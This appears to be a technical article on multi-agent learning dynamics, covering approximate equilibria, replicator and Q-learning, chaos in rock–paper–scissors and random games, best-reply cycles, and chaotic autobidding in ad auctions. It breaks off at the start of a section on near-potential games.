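# Approximate Convergence and Chaos in Multi-Agent Learning

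## What it means for learning to end near an equilibrium

Multi-agent learning is the study of several decision-makers who adjust their behaviour at the same time, each responding to results that the others help produce. Bidding programs in online advertising auctions and commuters choosing between two roads every morning both learn in this way. A single learner in a fixed environment can hope to find the best action and stay with it, but with several learners there is often no best action to find, because what works for one depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. In game theory, an equilibrium is a point where this adjustment could stop. Many ordinary learning rules never stop there, and instead circle or move chaotically, sometimes far from any equilibrium and sometimes close to one. "Close" can mean several different things, and a simple game called matching pennies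 is enough to distinguish most of them.

### Games and their equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the opponent if the sides agree and loses 1 to the opponent if they differ. The payoffs always add to zero, so the game is zero-sum. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A strategy profile lists one strategy per player. If the matcher shows heads with probability x and the opponent shows heads with probability y, the matcher's expected payoff per round is (2x − 1)(2y − 1) and the opponent's is the negative of that.

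A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has exactly one, x = y = ½, where both players choose heads half the time. At any other profile, at least one player can gain by switching. If the matcher leans towards heads, the opponent does best with tails; the matcher then prefers tails, the opponent switches to heads, and the cycle repeats.

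In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) also describes a stricter notion, the well-supported approximate equilibrium, in which every action a player uses must earn within ε of the best action's payoff. Suppose the matcher shows heads 60% of the time against a 50/50 opponent. The opponent expects 0 and could expect 0.2 by always showing tails, so this is a 0.2-approximate equilibrium. But the opponent shows heads half the time, which earns −0.2, while tails earns +0.2, so the profile is well-supported only for ε of at least 0.4.

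The quantal response equilibrium (QRE) models players who favour better actions without always picking the best. At a QRE each player's probabilities follow the softmax rule, given what the others do:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/T)

Here rᵢ is the expected payoff of action i and T is the exploration rate. As T approaches zero the player puts all weight on the best action, and as T grows the choice approaches a uniform draw. In matching pennies the QRE is 50/50 at every T, the same as the Nash equilibrium, so the game doesn't show how the two can differ. They do differ in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more than cooperating. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) uses a version in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium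 is mutual defection. At T = 1 the QRE has each player cooperating about 13% of the time, and either could gain about 0.25 by always defecting if the other's strategy stayed the same.

That loss has a general upper bound. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Beyond Strict Competition*, prove that with n actions per player and exploration rate T, every QRE is a (T ln n)-approximate Nash equilibrium. A player at a QRE maximises payoff plus T times the entropy of the strategy. Entropy measures randomness and runs from 0 for a pure strategy to ln n for a uniform one, so a player gives up at most T ln n in payoff for extra randomness. In the prisoner's dilemma at T = 1, the bound is 0.69, well above the actual loss of 0.25.

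### Distance in payoffs and distance in strategies

The number ε measures payoffs, not how far the strategies are from an equilibrium. The 60% matcher, for example, leaves the opponent a gain of 0.2. Dividing every payoff by 100 reduces that gain to 0.002 but leaves the equilibrium at 50/50 and the players' preferences unchanged. If both players in this rescaled game always show heads, the opponent loses 0.01 per round and would win 0.01 by switching to tails, a gain of only 0.02. The profile is therefore a 0.02-approximate equilibrium, even though it is as far from 50/50 as a profile can get.

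Even with the units fixed, an ε-equilibrium may have no exact equilibrium near it, as *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) warns. Its payoffs can also be very different from those at an exact equilibrium, as in a two-by-two game from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that has a single Nash equilibrium but where the opposite corner of the payoff table is also an ε-equilibrium at ε = 1.

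Conversely, a profile close enough to an equilibrium of a fixed game always leaves each player little to gain by deviating, because payoffs vary continuously with strategies. The set of ε-equilibria of a fixed game also shrinks onto the set of exact equilibria as ε goes to zero, a fact that *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses in a proof. But how small ε must be to constrain the players' strategies depends on the game. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, the two players' possible gains add up to 2|x − ½| + 2|y − ½|, where x and y are their probabilities of playing heads. If neither gain exceeds ε, the two distances from ½ add up to at most ε. With payoffs of ±0.01 the bound is 100ε, which excludes nothing at ε = 0.02. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) studies "approximation stable" games, in which every ε-equilibrium lies within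 a set distance of an exact one, and lists variants of matching pennies among them. Outside such games, a guarantee about payoffs and a guarantee about strategies need separate proofs.

### Learning rules and the equations of their motion

A learning rule determines how players' strategies change from one moment to the next, and the resulting motion is the learning dynamics. Multiplicative weights update (MWU) is among the most common. After each round a player multiplies the probability of each action by a factor exponential in its payoff, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

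new xᵢ = xᵢ exp(η rᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(η rⱼ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, write the rule with costs, multiplying by (1 − ε) raised to the cost, which is equivalent with η = ln(1/(1 − ε)). Their ε is a step size and is unrelated to approximate equilibria. Starting from x = 0.6, y = 0.5 with η = 0.1, the matcher's two actions are equally good, so x stays at 0.6, while the opponent's probability of heads falls to 0.49. In the next round, tails is slightly better for the matcher, and x moves to 0.599.

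Let η shrink towards zero, counting time in units of η, and the steps merge into a continuous motion called the replicator dynamics:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Here r̄ is the player's average payoff. An action gains probability if it does better than this average, at a rate proportional to its current probability. The equation comes from evolutionary game theory. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) derives it from a learning process in which each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned and turns the totals into probabilities with a softmax. In matching pennies the equations become dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2) and dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2). The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along any path, so play from any interior start other than 50/50 follows a closed loop forever. Starting from x = 0.6, y = 0.5, each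 player's probability of heads moves back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6.

Q-learning with softmax choice adds exploration. A player keeps a score Qᵢ for each action, updates it as

Qᵢ ← (1 − α) Qᵢ + α rᵢ

and chooses action i with probability exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T). The number α fixes how quickly old payoffs fade. To get a continuous equation, Kianercy and Galstyan cut time into short intervals, assume that the player samples actions and averages their rewards within each interval before updating, and let the intervals shrink, which gives dQᵢ/dt = α(rᵢ − Qᵢ). Differentiating the softmax formula then turns motion in the scores into motion in the probabilities. Since differences between scores equal T times differences between log-probabilities, the scores drop out altogether. After a change of time unit, what remains is

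dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ rᵢ − r̄ − T (ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ) ]

At T = 0 this is the replicator equation. For positive T, the extra term lowers the probability of actions the player already uses heavily and raises that of rare ones. The term arises because old payoffs fade, so it is absent in MWU, where the player gives all past payoffs equal weight. Setting the bracket to zero for every action gives the softmax formula of the QRE, so the interior rest points of Q-learning are exactly the quantal response equilibria. The equation leaves out the randomness of individual rounds and the size of each step. Step size matters because a large step can destabilise a rule whose continuous version is stable.

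Kianercy and Galstyan show that in matching pennies, any positive exploration by both players eliminates the closed loops. They write the dynamics in terms of the log-odds of each action and find that every region of starting points then shrinks in area at a constant rate proportional to the sum of the two exploration rates. The area inside a closed loop would stay constant, so no loop can exist, and play converges to 50/50.

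### Lyapunov functions, KL divergence and regret

Proofs that learning settles usually rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path of a system until the path reaches its limit set. For the rules above the usual candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For an equilibrium strategy p and a current strategy x it is

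D(p‖x) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ)

summed over the players as well. It is zero only when the two are equal, and it is not symmetric. Measured from 50/50, a matcher at 60% heads has D = 0.0204, and the reverse divergence is almost the same, 0.0201. At 99% heads the two values are 1.61 and 0.64, and at 100% the first is infinite while the second is only ln 2. A finite bound on D(p‖x) thus keeps every equilibrium action in use, although a large bound permits strategies a long way from p.

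Under the replicator dynamics in matching pennies the divergence from equilibrium stays constant, which is the closed loop in another form. Under Q-learning it falls. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove this for every network zero-sum game, meaning a game played in pairs along the links of a network in which all players' payoffs always sum to zero. If every player explores at rate T,

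dD(p‖x)/dt = −T Σₖ [ D(pₖ‖xₖ) + D(xₖ‖pₖ) ]

where k runs over the players and p is the QRE. The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at p. It follows that the game has only one QRE and that play approaches it exponentially fast from any interior start. Their result covers weighted versions of these games and players with different exploration rates, as long as all the rates are positive.

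Regret is measured over a whole history of play rather than at a single profile. It is how much better a player would have done with the best fixed action in hindsight. If the opponent showed heads in 60 rounds out of 100 and the matcher broke even, always showing heads would have earned 20, so the matcher's regret is 20, or 0.2 per round. In matching pennies the two players' actual payoffs cancel, so their regrets per round add up to 2|x̄ − ½| + 2|ȳ − ½|, where x̄ and ȳ are the average probabilities of heads. If both players' regret per round goes to zero, their average play must therefore go to 50/50. This argument does not restrict play in any particular round.

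### Chaos

Chaos is deterministic motion that never settles or repeats and in which tiny differences in the starting point grow large. Researchers have found it in many learning rules. Sato and Crutchfield (2003), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, already list it among the outcomes of the equations they derive from reinforcement learners. Matching pennies in continuous time cannot be chaotic because its state, the pair (x, y), has only two dimensions. As Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) recall in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem implies that two-dimensional systems can end only in rest points or cycles. Chaos needs at least three dimensions in continuous time, but it can occur in one dimension when a rule moves in discrete steps.

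Chaos has several formal definitions, and the strength of a claim of chaos depends on which one it uses. The most common definition in this literature goes back to Li and Yorke. Two starting points form a scrambled pair if their paths come arbitrarily close infinitely often and move apart by more than some fixed amount infinitely often. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) calls a system Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points in which every pair is scrambled. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) also requires a repeating path of every whole-number period.

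Li and Yorke (1975) proved that a continuous map from an interval to itself meets both conditions if it moves some point up twice and then, on the third step, back to its starting position or below. The logistic map, which sends x to 4x(1 − x), meets them because it takes 0.15 to 0.51, then to 0.9996, then to 0.0016. This example is relevant to learning because Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, reduce some step-by-step bidding algorithms to the logistic map.

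Anagnostides and colleagues also point out a weakness of the definition, which is that the scrambled set may have measure zero, so a randomly chosen start would almost surely miss it. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos shows that complicated paths exist, but it doesn't show that learners are likely to follow one. Sensitivity to initial conditions is a property of every start, and means that arbitrarily close to any start there is another whose path is at some time at least a fixed distance away. The usual numerical test is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which neighbouring paths separate, which is unrelated to a Lyapunov function. Sensitivity alone is not enough for chaos, since the map that doubles every number is sensitive but sends every nonzero start off to infinity. Devaney's definition therefore also requires that every start has repeating paths arbitrarily close to it,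 and that some path from any small interval of starts eventually reaches any other interval.

Strategies are probabilities, so chaotic learning is always trivially bounded. It can also be bounded in the sense that matters, by staying in a region smaller than the whole space of strategies. Bielawski and colleagues study a large population that uses MWU to choose between two routes, with an equilibrium share of 38% on the first route. Their simulations show that, for a range of learning rates, once the share enters one of three separate intervals, it visits the three in a fixed order and never leaves them. At some of these rates, the share's position within each interval never settles into a repeating pattern. An observer could then predict which interval comes next, but not the exact share far ahead.

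### Four claims about where learning ends

"Learning reaches equilibrium" can stand for any of four claims. Last-iterate convergence means that play itself, and not only its average, approaches an equilibrium. Approximate convergence means that play enters a bounded region around an equilibrium and stays there, whether or not it ever comes to rest. Time-average convergence means that the running average of play approaches an equilibrium, though play itself may not. The fourth claim, that play is an ε-approximate equilibrium, concerns the payoffs at a given moment, so one can make it about a single profile, about every profile on a path, or about an average. Matching pennies separates them when the opponent starts at 50% and the matcher at one of two values:

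| Claim | Replicator (T = 0), matcher starts at 60% heads | Replicator (T = 0), matcher starts at 99% heads | Q-learning, any T > 0, either start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play converges to 50/50 | No, it loops | No, it loops | Yes |
| Both players stay within 0.1 of 50/50 | Yes | No, heads swings between 1% and 99% | Yes, after some time |
| The average of play converges to 50/50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
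| Every profile is a 0.21-approximate equilibrium | Yes | No, the gain reaches at least 0.98 | Yes, after some time |

The averages in the two replicator columns follow from a theorem of Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, which covers zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. Average convergence guarantees little about any given round. The average from the 99% start is as good as the average from the 60% start, but the path from 99% passes through profiles that one side could exploit for almost the full stake. A claim of approximate convergence also has to give the size of the region and the starting points it covers. Each replicator loop stays within some distance of 50/50, but that distance depends entirely on where play began, so a theorem that keeps every path in the same region is much more useful.

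Hussain and colleagues prove a theorem of this stronger kind for Q-learning in games close to a network zero-sum game, and the size of the region can be computed in advance. They state that the theorem leaves open whether play settles at a point inside the region. Play may cycle there or be chaotic, and the bound holds either way. The bound limits KL divergence, so a statement about payoffs takes another step. For example, in matching pennies, if both players keep their probability of heads within d of ½, neither can gain more than 2d + 4d² by changing strategy alone. The centre of the region is a QRE, which is only an approximate Nash equilibrium.

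### Grades of "Nash-convergent"

Even the first claim comes in several strengths. Biggar and colleagues sort them into grades:

- Grade A requires that from every starting profile play has a limit, and that the limit is a Nash equilibrium.
- Grade B adds a Lyapunov function that falls whenever play is not at a Nash equilibrium.
- Grades A⁺ and B⁺ add that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Grade C is B⁺ with the further demand that the Lyapunov function takes the same value at all equilibria in one connected set.

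Grade A permits a ring of unstable equilibria, in which one path leads from a first equilibrium to a second and another leads back. Each path ends at an equilibrium, but a slight disturbance there sends play on to the next one, and repeated disturbances keep it circling. Grade B excludes this and guarantees that at least some equilibria hold nearby play close to them. Any grade A or B dynamic can be made to meet the plus condition by slowing it by a factor that vanishes only at equilibria. The impossibility theorem in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) rules out grade C, the most demanding, for some games.

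The replicator dynamics fails grade A in matching pennies unless both players start at 50/50. Q-learning with positive T does much better there, but it also fails because a player who starts with a pure strategy never leaves it, as the Q-learning equation multiplies every change by the current probability. Q-learning fails more seriously in the prisoner's dilemma, where every interior path converges to a QRE that is not a Nash equilibrium. On this scale, a rule that always settles within T ln n of equilibrium payoffs scores no higher than one that cycles forever.

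## Learning rules found to cycle and turn chaotic, 1964 to 2026

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, each player tallies the opponent's past actions and plays the best reply to their frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games these frequencies always converge to a Nash equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a non-zero-sum game in which they never converge.

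### Shapley's cycle

Up to a relabelling of the actions, Shapley's game is rock–paper–scissors in which the winner of a round earns 1, the loser earns 0, and both players earn 0 for a tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and earn an average of 1/3 per round.

Suppose the first player plays rock and the second plays paper. The second player is winning, so has no reason to change. The first player stays on rock only because scissors, the second player's previous choice, still leads the tally. Once the count for paper passes the count for scissors, the first player switches to scissors and starts to win. The second player then stays on paper until the first player's scissors outnumber their rocks, and switches to rock. Play goes through six pairs of actions in this way, with a winner in every round, and returns to rock against paper.

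Each run is longer than the one before, because the action now being played has to overcome a lead that the opponent's previous action built up over two runs. In the long run the growth factor g satisfies g³ = g² + 1, which gives about 1.47. A run of 100 rounds leads to runs of about 147, 215 and 315, and each full circuit takes about ten times as long as the last. Because the runs grow in proportion to the time already elapsed, play in Shapley's game doesn't converge even in time average. Each action's share of all rounds so far keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%, against 33% at equilibrium. The players nevertheless earn more than at equilibrium, with a combined payoff of 1 in every round compared with an average of 2/3.

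### Chaos in rock–paper–scissors

Fictitious play jumps from one action to another. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer instead studied players who shift their probabilities gradually, by the replicator equations. In their version of rock–paper–scissors, a win pays 1, a loss pays −1, and a tie pays ε₁ to the first player and ε₂ to the second, both between −1 and 1. The game is zero-sum when ε₁ + ε₂ = 0. In the limit where both tie payoffs reach −1, adding 1 to every payoff and then halving it gives Shapley's game.

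The sum ε₁ + ε₂ controls how far play can get from the equilibrium, which again has both players choosing each action a third of the time. If t is the current probability of a tie, the replicator equations give

dD/dt = (ε₁ + ε₂)(t − 1/3)

where D is the KL divergence of the two strategies from equilibrium. In the zero-sum case D never changes, so play neither approaches the equilibrium nor drifts away from it. Sato and colleagues express the same fact in the language of physics: the system is Hamiltonian, like the motion of planets, and has no attractors. D is constant in matching pennies too, but rock–paper–scissors has four free probabilities instead of two. Fixing D leaves three dimensions, which is enough room for chaos.

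"Chaos in learning a simple two-player game" (2002) simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs ε₁ and ε₂ for ties. The second player always started at 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors. The first started at 50% rock and between 1% and 25% paper, with the rest on scissors. When both tie payoffs were zero, every path was regular. At ε₁ = 0.25 and ε₂ = −0.25, the starts with 1%, 2% and 3% paper had positive Lyapunov exponents. The largest was about 0.049, which means nearby paths moved apart by a factor of e roughly every 20 units of time. At ε₁ = 0.5, the start with 4% paper also had a positive exponent. Starts nearer the equilibrium remained regular in these runs. However, regular and chaotic paths are so finely interwoven that nobody can tell from an arbitrary start which kind will follow.

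The conserved quantity in Sato and colleagues' work also gives the distance from equilibrium, which they did not set out to measure. From the most lopsided start, D stays at about 0.96 forever. This bound is weak, because if one player were exactly at equilibrium, the other could still play a single move with up to 90% probability. Average payoffs along every path equal those at equilibrium, but payoffs on individual rounds vary more, so a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium.

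Even this bound fails when the game is not zero-sum. With ε₁ = −0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, D rises whenever ties are rarer than one in three, and play spirals out towards the edge of the strategy space. Near the edge, the players switch from nearly pure rock to paper to scissors, and the time they spend near each strategy grows linearly with elapsed time, as the runs do in Shapley's game. With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = −0.05, play also moves towards the edge, but the time spent near each strategy varies irregularly, and this chaotic transient continues indefinitely.

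The 2002 paper also gives a reason to think intelligent players might behave chaotically. An opponent who notices a regular cycle can predict the next moves and exploit them, so a learner who cycles predictably is probably too crude a model of a person. A chaotic path is hard to predict, and the paper conjectures that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos. The conjecture is still unproven, and the argument does not account for how much the players know about each other's learning rules.

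Players following replicator dynamics never discount old payoffs. When old payoffs fade, as in Q-learning, the dynamics generally become dissipative, meaning that regions of starting points shrink over time. Sato and Crutchfield found chaos there too, along with limit cycles, which are loops that attract nearby paths. The next question was how often these behaviors occur in games not chosen for their symmetry.

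### Random games with two players

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies learning in two-player games drawn at random. Each player has 50 actions, so the players' mixed strategies together have 98 dimensions. The payoffs come from a normal distribution with an adjustable correlation Γ between what the two players earn from the same outcome. The game is zero-sum at Γ = −1, and the two payoffs are unrelated at Γ = 0. Each game stays fixed while the players learn.

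The learning rule is a form of experience-weighted attraction, which experimental economists fit to data on how people play games. Apart from the scale of the scores, it is the same as Q-learning with exploration rate T = α/β, where α is the rate of memory loss and β, the intensity of choice, sets how strongly players favor actions with high scores. A run that "converges" here has therefore reached a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which may not be near a Nash equilibrium.

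With β held at 0.01, the outcome depended mainly on Γ and α:

| Payoffs and memory | What the players' strategies did |
|---|---|
| Near zero-sum, short memory | Converged to a fixed point |
| Close to the boundary between the regions | Varied from game to game, with limit cycles common |
| Uncorrelated, long memory | Moved chaotically |
| Moderately opposed (Γ near −0.6), very long memory | Moved chaotically, in the most dimensions |

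The published version, Galla and Farmer (2013), adds a regime with a very large number of stable fixed points, which occurs when memory is long and payoffs are positively correlated. The fixed point the players reach then depends on where they start.

Galla and Farmer estimated the dimension of the attractor from the Lyapunov exponents. An observer can learn to forecast a cycle or a low-dimensional chaotic path from past data, but the amount of data required rises steeply with the dimension. In the most extreme example they show, an action is very likely in short bursts, but for long periods its probability falls as low as 10⁻⁷². They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any rule that works from past play. This goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from one family of rules.

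Galla and Farmer measured only whether play settled. To find where instability begins, they ran games for 15,000 steps and counted a run as settled if small disturbances of its final state died out and its strategies had almost stopped fluctuating over the last third of the run. A run that circled closely around a QRE would fail, as would one that roamed the whole strategy space. They warn that a slowly converging run could also fail. For the dimension estimates, they discarded runs whose estimate had not stabilised within a million steps, which removed most of the very high-dimensional cases.

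Whether people learn in the chaotic region is less clear. Pooled laboratory data suggest a ratio α/β of about 0.03, which can put players in that region if the game is far enough from zero-sum. But the laboratory games had few actions, and Galla and Farmer urge caution in applying the numbers to games with 50. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports low-dimensional chaos even with only two actions per player.

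### More players

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the same design to p players. Simulation becomes impractical as players are added, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs. They simulated games with two, three, four and five players and 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively, and relied on a calculation for the limit of infinitely many actions.

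When payoffs are uncorrelated the calculation is short enough to follow. Let q be the average squared probability of an action, in units where a uniform strategy gives every action the value 1, so that q is larger when play is more concentrated. If the players sit at a fixed point, q must satisfy

q = exp( (β/α)² q^(p−1) )

Concentrated play makes some actions look much better than others, and that concentrates play further. With s = q^(p−1), the equation becomes ln s = (p − 1)(β/α)² s. Since ln s / s is never larger than 1/e, there is a solution only if

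α/β ≥ √( e (p − 1) )

The fixed point disappears below that value, which is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 3.30 for five, and grows without limit as the number of players p increases. For large p, roughly the same threshold holds for every negative Γ, so the unstable region eventually covers any fixed combination of Γ and α/β.

The effect of a third player is clearest in zero-sum games. With two players, any memory loss stabilises learning in a random zero-sum game, consistent with the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues. With three or more, chaos persists over a range of memory-loss rates. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only games in which all payoffs arise between pairs of players, because a random three-player game is hardly ever of that kind.

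However, the growth of the chaotic region depends on a choice of units. With more opponents, each action's expected payoff averages over more combinations of their moves, so the differences between actions shrink. Sanders and colleagues compensate by multiplying the intensity of choice by √(N^(p−1)), where N is the number of actions and p the number of players. Without this scaling, and with exploration measured against the standard deviation of the raw payoffs, the threshold becomes √(e(p − 1)/N^(p−1)). Taken at face value, this formula gives a threshold for ten actions of 0.52 with two players, 0.23 with three and 0.03 with five. At a fixed exploration rate, players would therefore settle more easily in larger random games, and chaos spreads with the number of players only if they choose more sharply as the game gets bigger. This threshold also describes typical random games, whereas the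 guaranteed thresholds that theorists proved from 2023 onwards must hold for the worst game in a class.

In the simulations, a run counted as settled if every probability varied by less than 1% within a batch of 10,000 steps, and as a limit cycle if the strategies kept returning to within 0.1% of an earlier state. Runs that did neither in 500,000 steps counted as chaotic. These included long transients that would eventually have collapsed to a fixed point, which occurred for some parameters. The paper reports that Lyapunov exponents confirm chaos in most of the unstable region, but it doesn't give their values or measure distance from an equilibrium. The calculated boundary of the unstable region matched the simulations well for two players with 50 actions, but overstated the region for five players with four actions.

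### Best-reply cycles as a predictor

These studies show when learning fails to settle but don't identify what in the payoffs causes it. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for the cause in the mechanism that drives Shapley's game. In their model, two players take turns making the best reply to the other's last move. In any finite game without ties between payoffs, this process ends either at a pure Nash equilibrium or in a closed loop of best replies. Shapley's game has no pure equilibrium and one loop, in which each player moves three times.

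In one four-by-four game, two actions of each player form a loop and another pair of actions is a pure equilibrium. The predicted share of non-converging runs is the number of actions per player on loops, divided by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. Here that is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. The formula ignores how the remaining actions lead into the loops, on the assumption that this averages out over many games.

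Pangallo and colleagues then tested the prediction on six learning rules:

- Bush–Mosteller reinforcement learning, in which players repeat moves that paid well
- fictitious play
- replicator dynamics
- experience-weighted attraction
- a noisy version of the same rule, in which players respond to single observed moves
- a version in which players anticipate the opponent's next update

They drew 1,000 games with 20 actions per player, ran each rule from 100 random starts per game, and checked whether each run had converged to a pure or mixed Nash equilibrium. For every rule, the predicted shares of runs that failed to converge explained more than 75% of the variation in the observed shares. The match improved when they replaced each payoff table with one containing 1 for every best reply and 0 everywhere else. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from payoff sizes, which best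 replies don't reflect.

The prediction works on average but can be wrong for individual games. Fictitious play converged more often than predicted because it can reach mixed equilibria, while turn-taking best replies cannot. Some runs failed to converge even in games without loops. The study recorded only whether each run converged, not how close the non-converging runs came to an equilibrium.

Loops are common. With ten actions per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of random games have at least one. Pangallo and colleagues conclude that equilibrium is typically an unrealistic assumption for complicated, competitive games, unless the games people design have some special feature that makes loops rare.

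### Why many players can make a pure equilibrium reachable

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They draw a graph whose points are all the combinations of pure actions, with an arrow wherever one player can gain by switching to a best reply. A pure Nash equilibrium is a point with no arrow leading out. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and a path of arrows leads from every non-equilibrium point to every pure equilibrium. They prove that when n players each have at most a constant times √(n/ln n) actions, at least a share 1 − e^(−cn) of the games that have a pure equilibrium are connected, for some constant c > 0.

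In a connected game, a simple rule called best response with inertia reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one and never leaves it. In each round, each player either makes the best reply to the others' last actions or, with some fixed probability, repeats their own previous action. Because of this random timing, play eventually follows a path in the graph that leads to an equilibrium. This is last-iterate convergence to an exact equilibrium, not an approximate one. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes, and a game with 20 players and two actions each has over a million action combinations.

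Cycles are even more common in games with many players than in the two-player studies. Johnston and colleagues show that, among games with a pure equilibrium, the share without any cycle is at most e^(−cn2ⁿ), which is tiny even for moderate n. With many players, however, play can get out of a cycle. In a two-player game, each best reply depends on one opponent's action, so once both players are using actions from a loop, every further best reply lies in the same loop, even with inertia. With 20 players and two actions each, about ten players would want to switch at a typical combination of actions, and each switch leads to a different combination. A cycle therefore has many exits, and play eventually takes one when players switch at random times.

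The two results also cover different games. Johnston and colleagues leave out games with no pure equilibrium, which make up about 37% of large games when payoffs are independent, and they count every ranking of outcomes equally, which gives strongly opposed interests almost no weight. Pangallo and colleagues include games with no pure equilibrium and study opposed payoffs in particular. Johnston and colleagues report that if the number of players stays fixed while the number of actions grows, the connected share tends to a limit strictly below one. Galla and Farmer, like Pangallo and colleagues, worked in that setting, with two players and 20 or 50 actions. Sanders and colleagues used more players, but their players adjust probabilities smoothly and deterministically, so they never make the random jumps that let a player with inertia escape.

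### Chaos in advertising auctions

By 2026 the research had extended to advertising auctions. Advertisers increasingly leave their bids to automated bidders, which try to win as much value as possible while keeping total payments below the value won. Each bidder multiplies its value for an item by a number m to set its bid, and in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid. The simplest rule raises m while the value won exceeds payments and lowers it otherwise. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this rule can behave chaotically. Earlier work had found only quasi-periodic motion, which is far easier to predict.

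Their smallest example has two bidders and two items. Each bidder values one item at 2 and the other at 1, with the preferences reversed. If both use the same multiplier m, each wins its preferred item and pays m, so the slack is 2 − m. Updating in steps of size η gives

m → m · exp( η (2 − m) )

For η below 1, the multiplier settles at 2, where payments equal value. At η = ln 3, about 1.10, it alternates between 1 and 3. From η = ln 5, about 1.61, a path of period three exists, which implies chaos by Li and Yorke's theorem. Forbidding multipliers below 1, which no sensible bidder would use, removes the chaos in this example but leaves the multiplier alternating between two values. Large steps also destabilise learning in congestion games. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* shows a fixed point giving way to instability or chaos as two groups of learners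 learn faster.

Anagnostides and colleagues compare average outcomes with those at equilibrium, but do not measure how far bids stray from it. In the two-bidder example, simulated average revenue stays at the equilibrium value of 4 even when bids are chaotic. This is because each round changes ln m by η(2 − m). Since m stays bounded and away from zero, these changes must average zero over time, so m averages 2.

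Time-averaging protects the outcome in the first example but not in a second, which uses a closely related rule. There, a single bidder faces items with a range of reserve prices, the lowest prices the seller will accept. With multiplier m, the bidder wins items worth m and pays m²/2, and a plain gradient step produces the logistic map. The changes in m average out only if the mean of m equals the mean of m²/2, so any variation in m pushes its mean below the equilibrium value of 2. At step size 3, where the logistic map is fully chaotic, the average value won is 4/3, a third less than at equilibrium.

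Both examples need large steps. The other main result in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* concerns the continuous-time version of the rule, dm/dt = slack, and so does not depend on step size. Its starting point is Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit whose voltages and current move chaotically. To reproduce the circuit's equations, some bidders must be able to push others' multipliers up, yet in an auction a higher bid can only raise a rival's price and push its multiplier down. Anagnostides and colleagues get round this with an auxiliary bidder for each variable, whose multiplier m̄ follows

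dm̄/dt = λ(3 − m − m̄)

For large λ it stays close to 3 − m, so competing against the auxiliary bidder has the same effect as being helped by the original one. They prove that a suitable auction market can match the circuit's equations to any accuracy. Systems with nearly the same equations can behave differently in the long run, so they tested the market itself. At λ = 100, its largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.14. In numerical tests at a considerably larger λ, the market also met a geometric condition that implies infinitely many repeating paths, but they did not verify this with interval arithmetic, which has been done for the circuit. Both tests concern instability rather than distance from an equilibrium.

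## Games close to a potential game, from 2011

Most studies of cycling and chaos recorded whether play settled, which leaves open how far from equilibrium it strays when it doesn't. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, found a way to bound that distance for games that resemble a potential game. In a potential game, one function φ, the potential, records every player's gain from changing their own strategy. If profiles p and q differ only in the action of player m, whose payoff is u_m, then

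u_m(q) − u_m(p) = φ(q) − φ(p)

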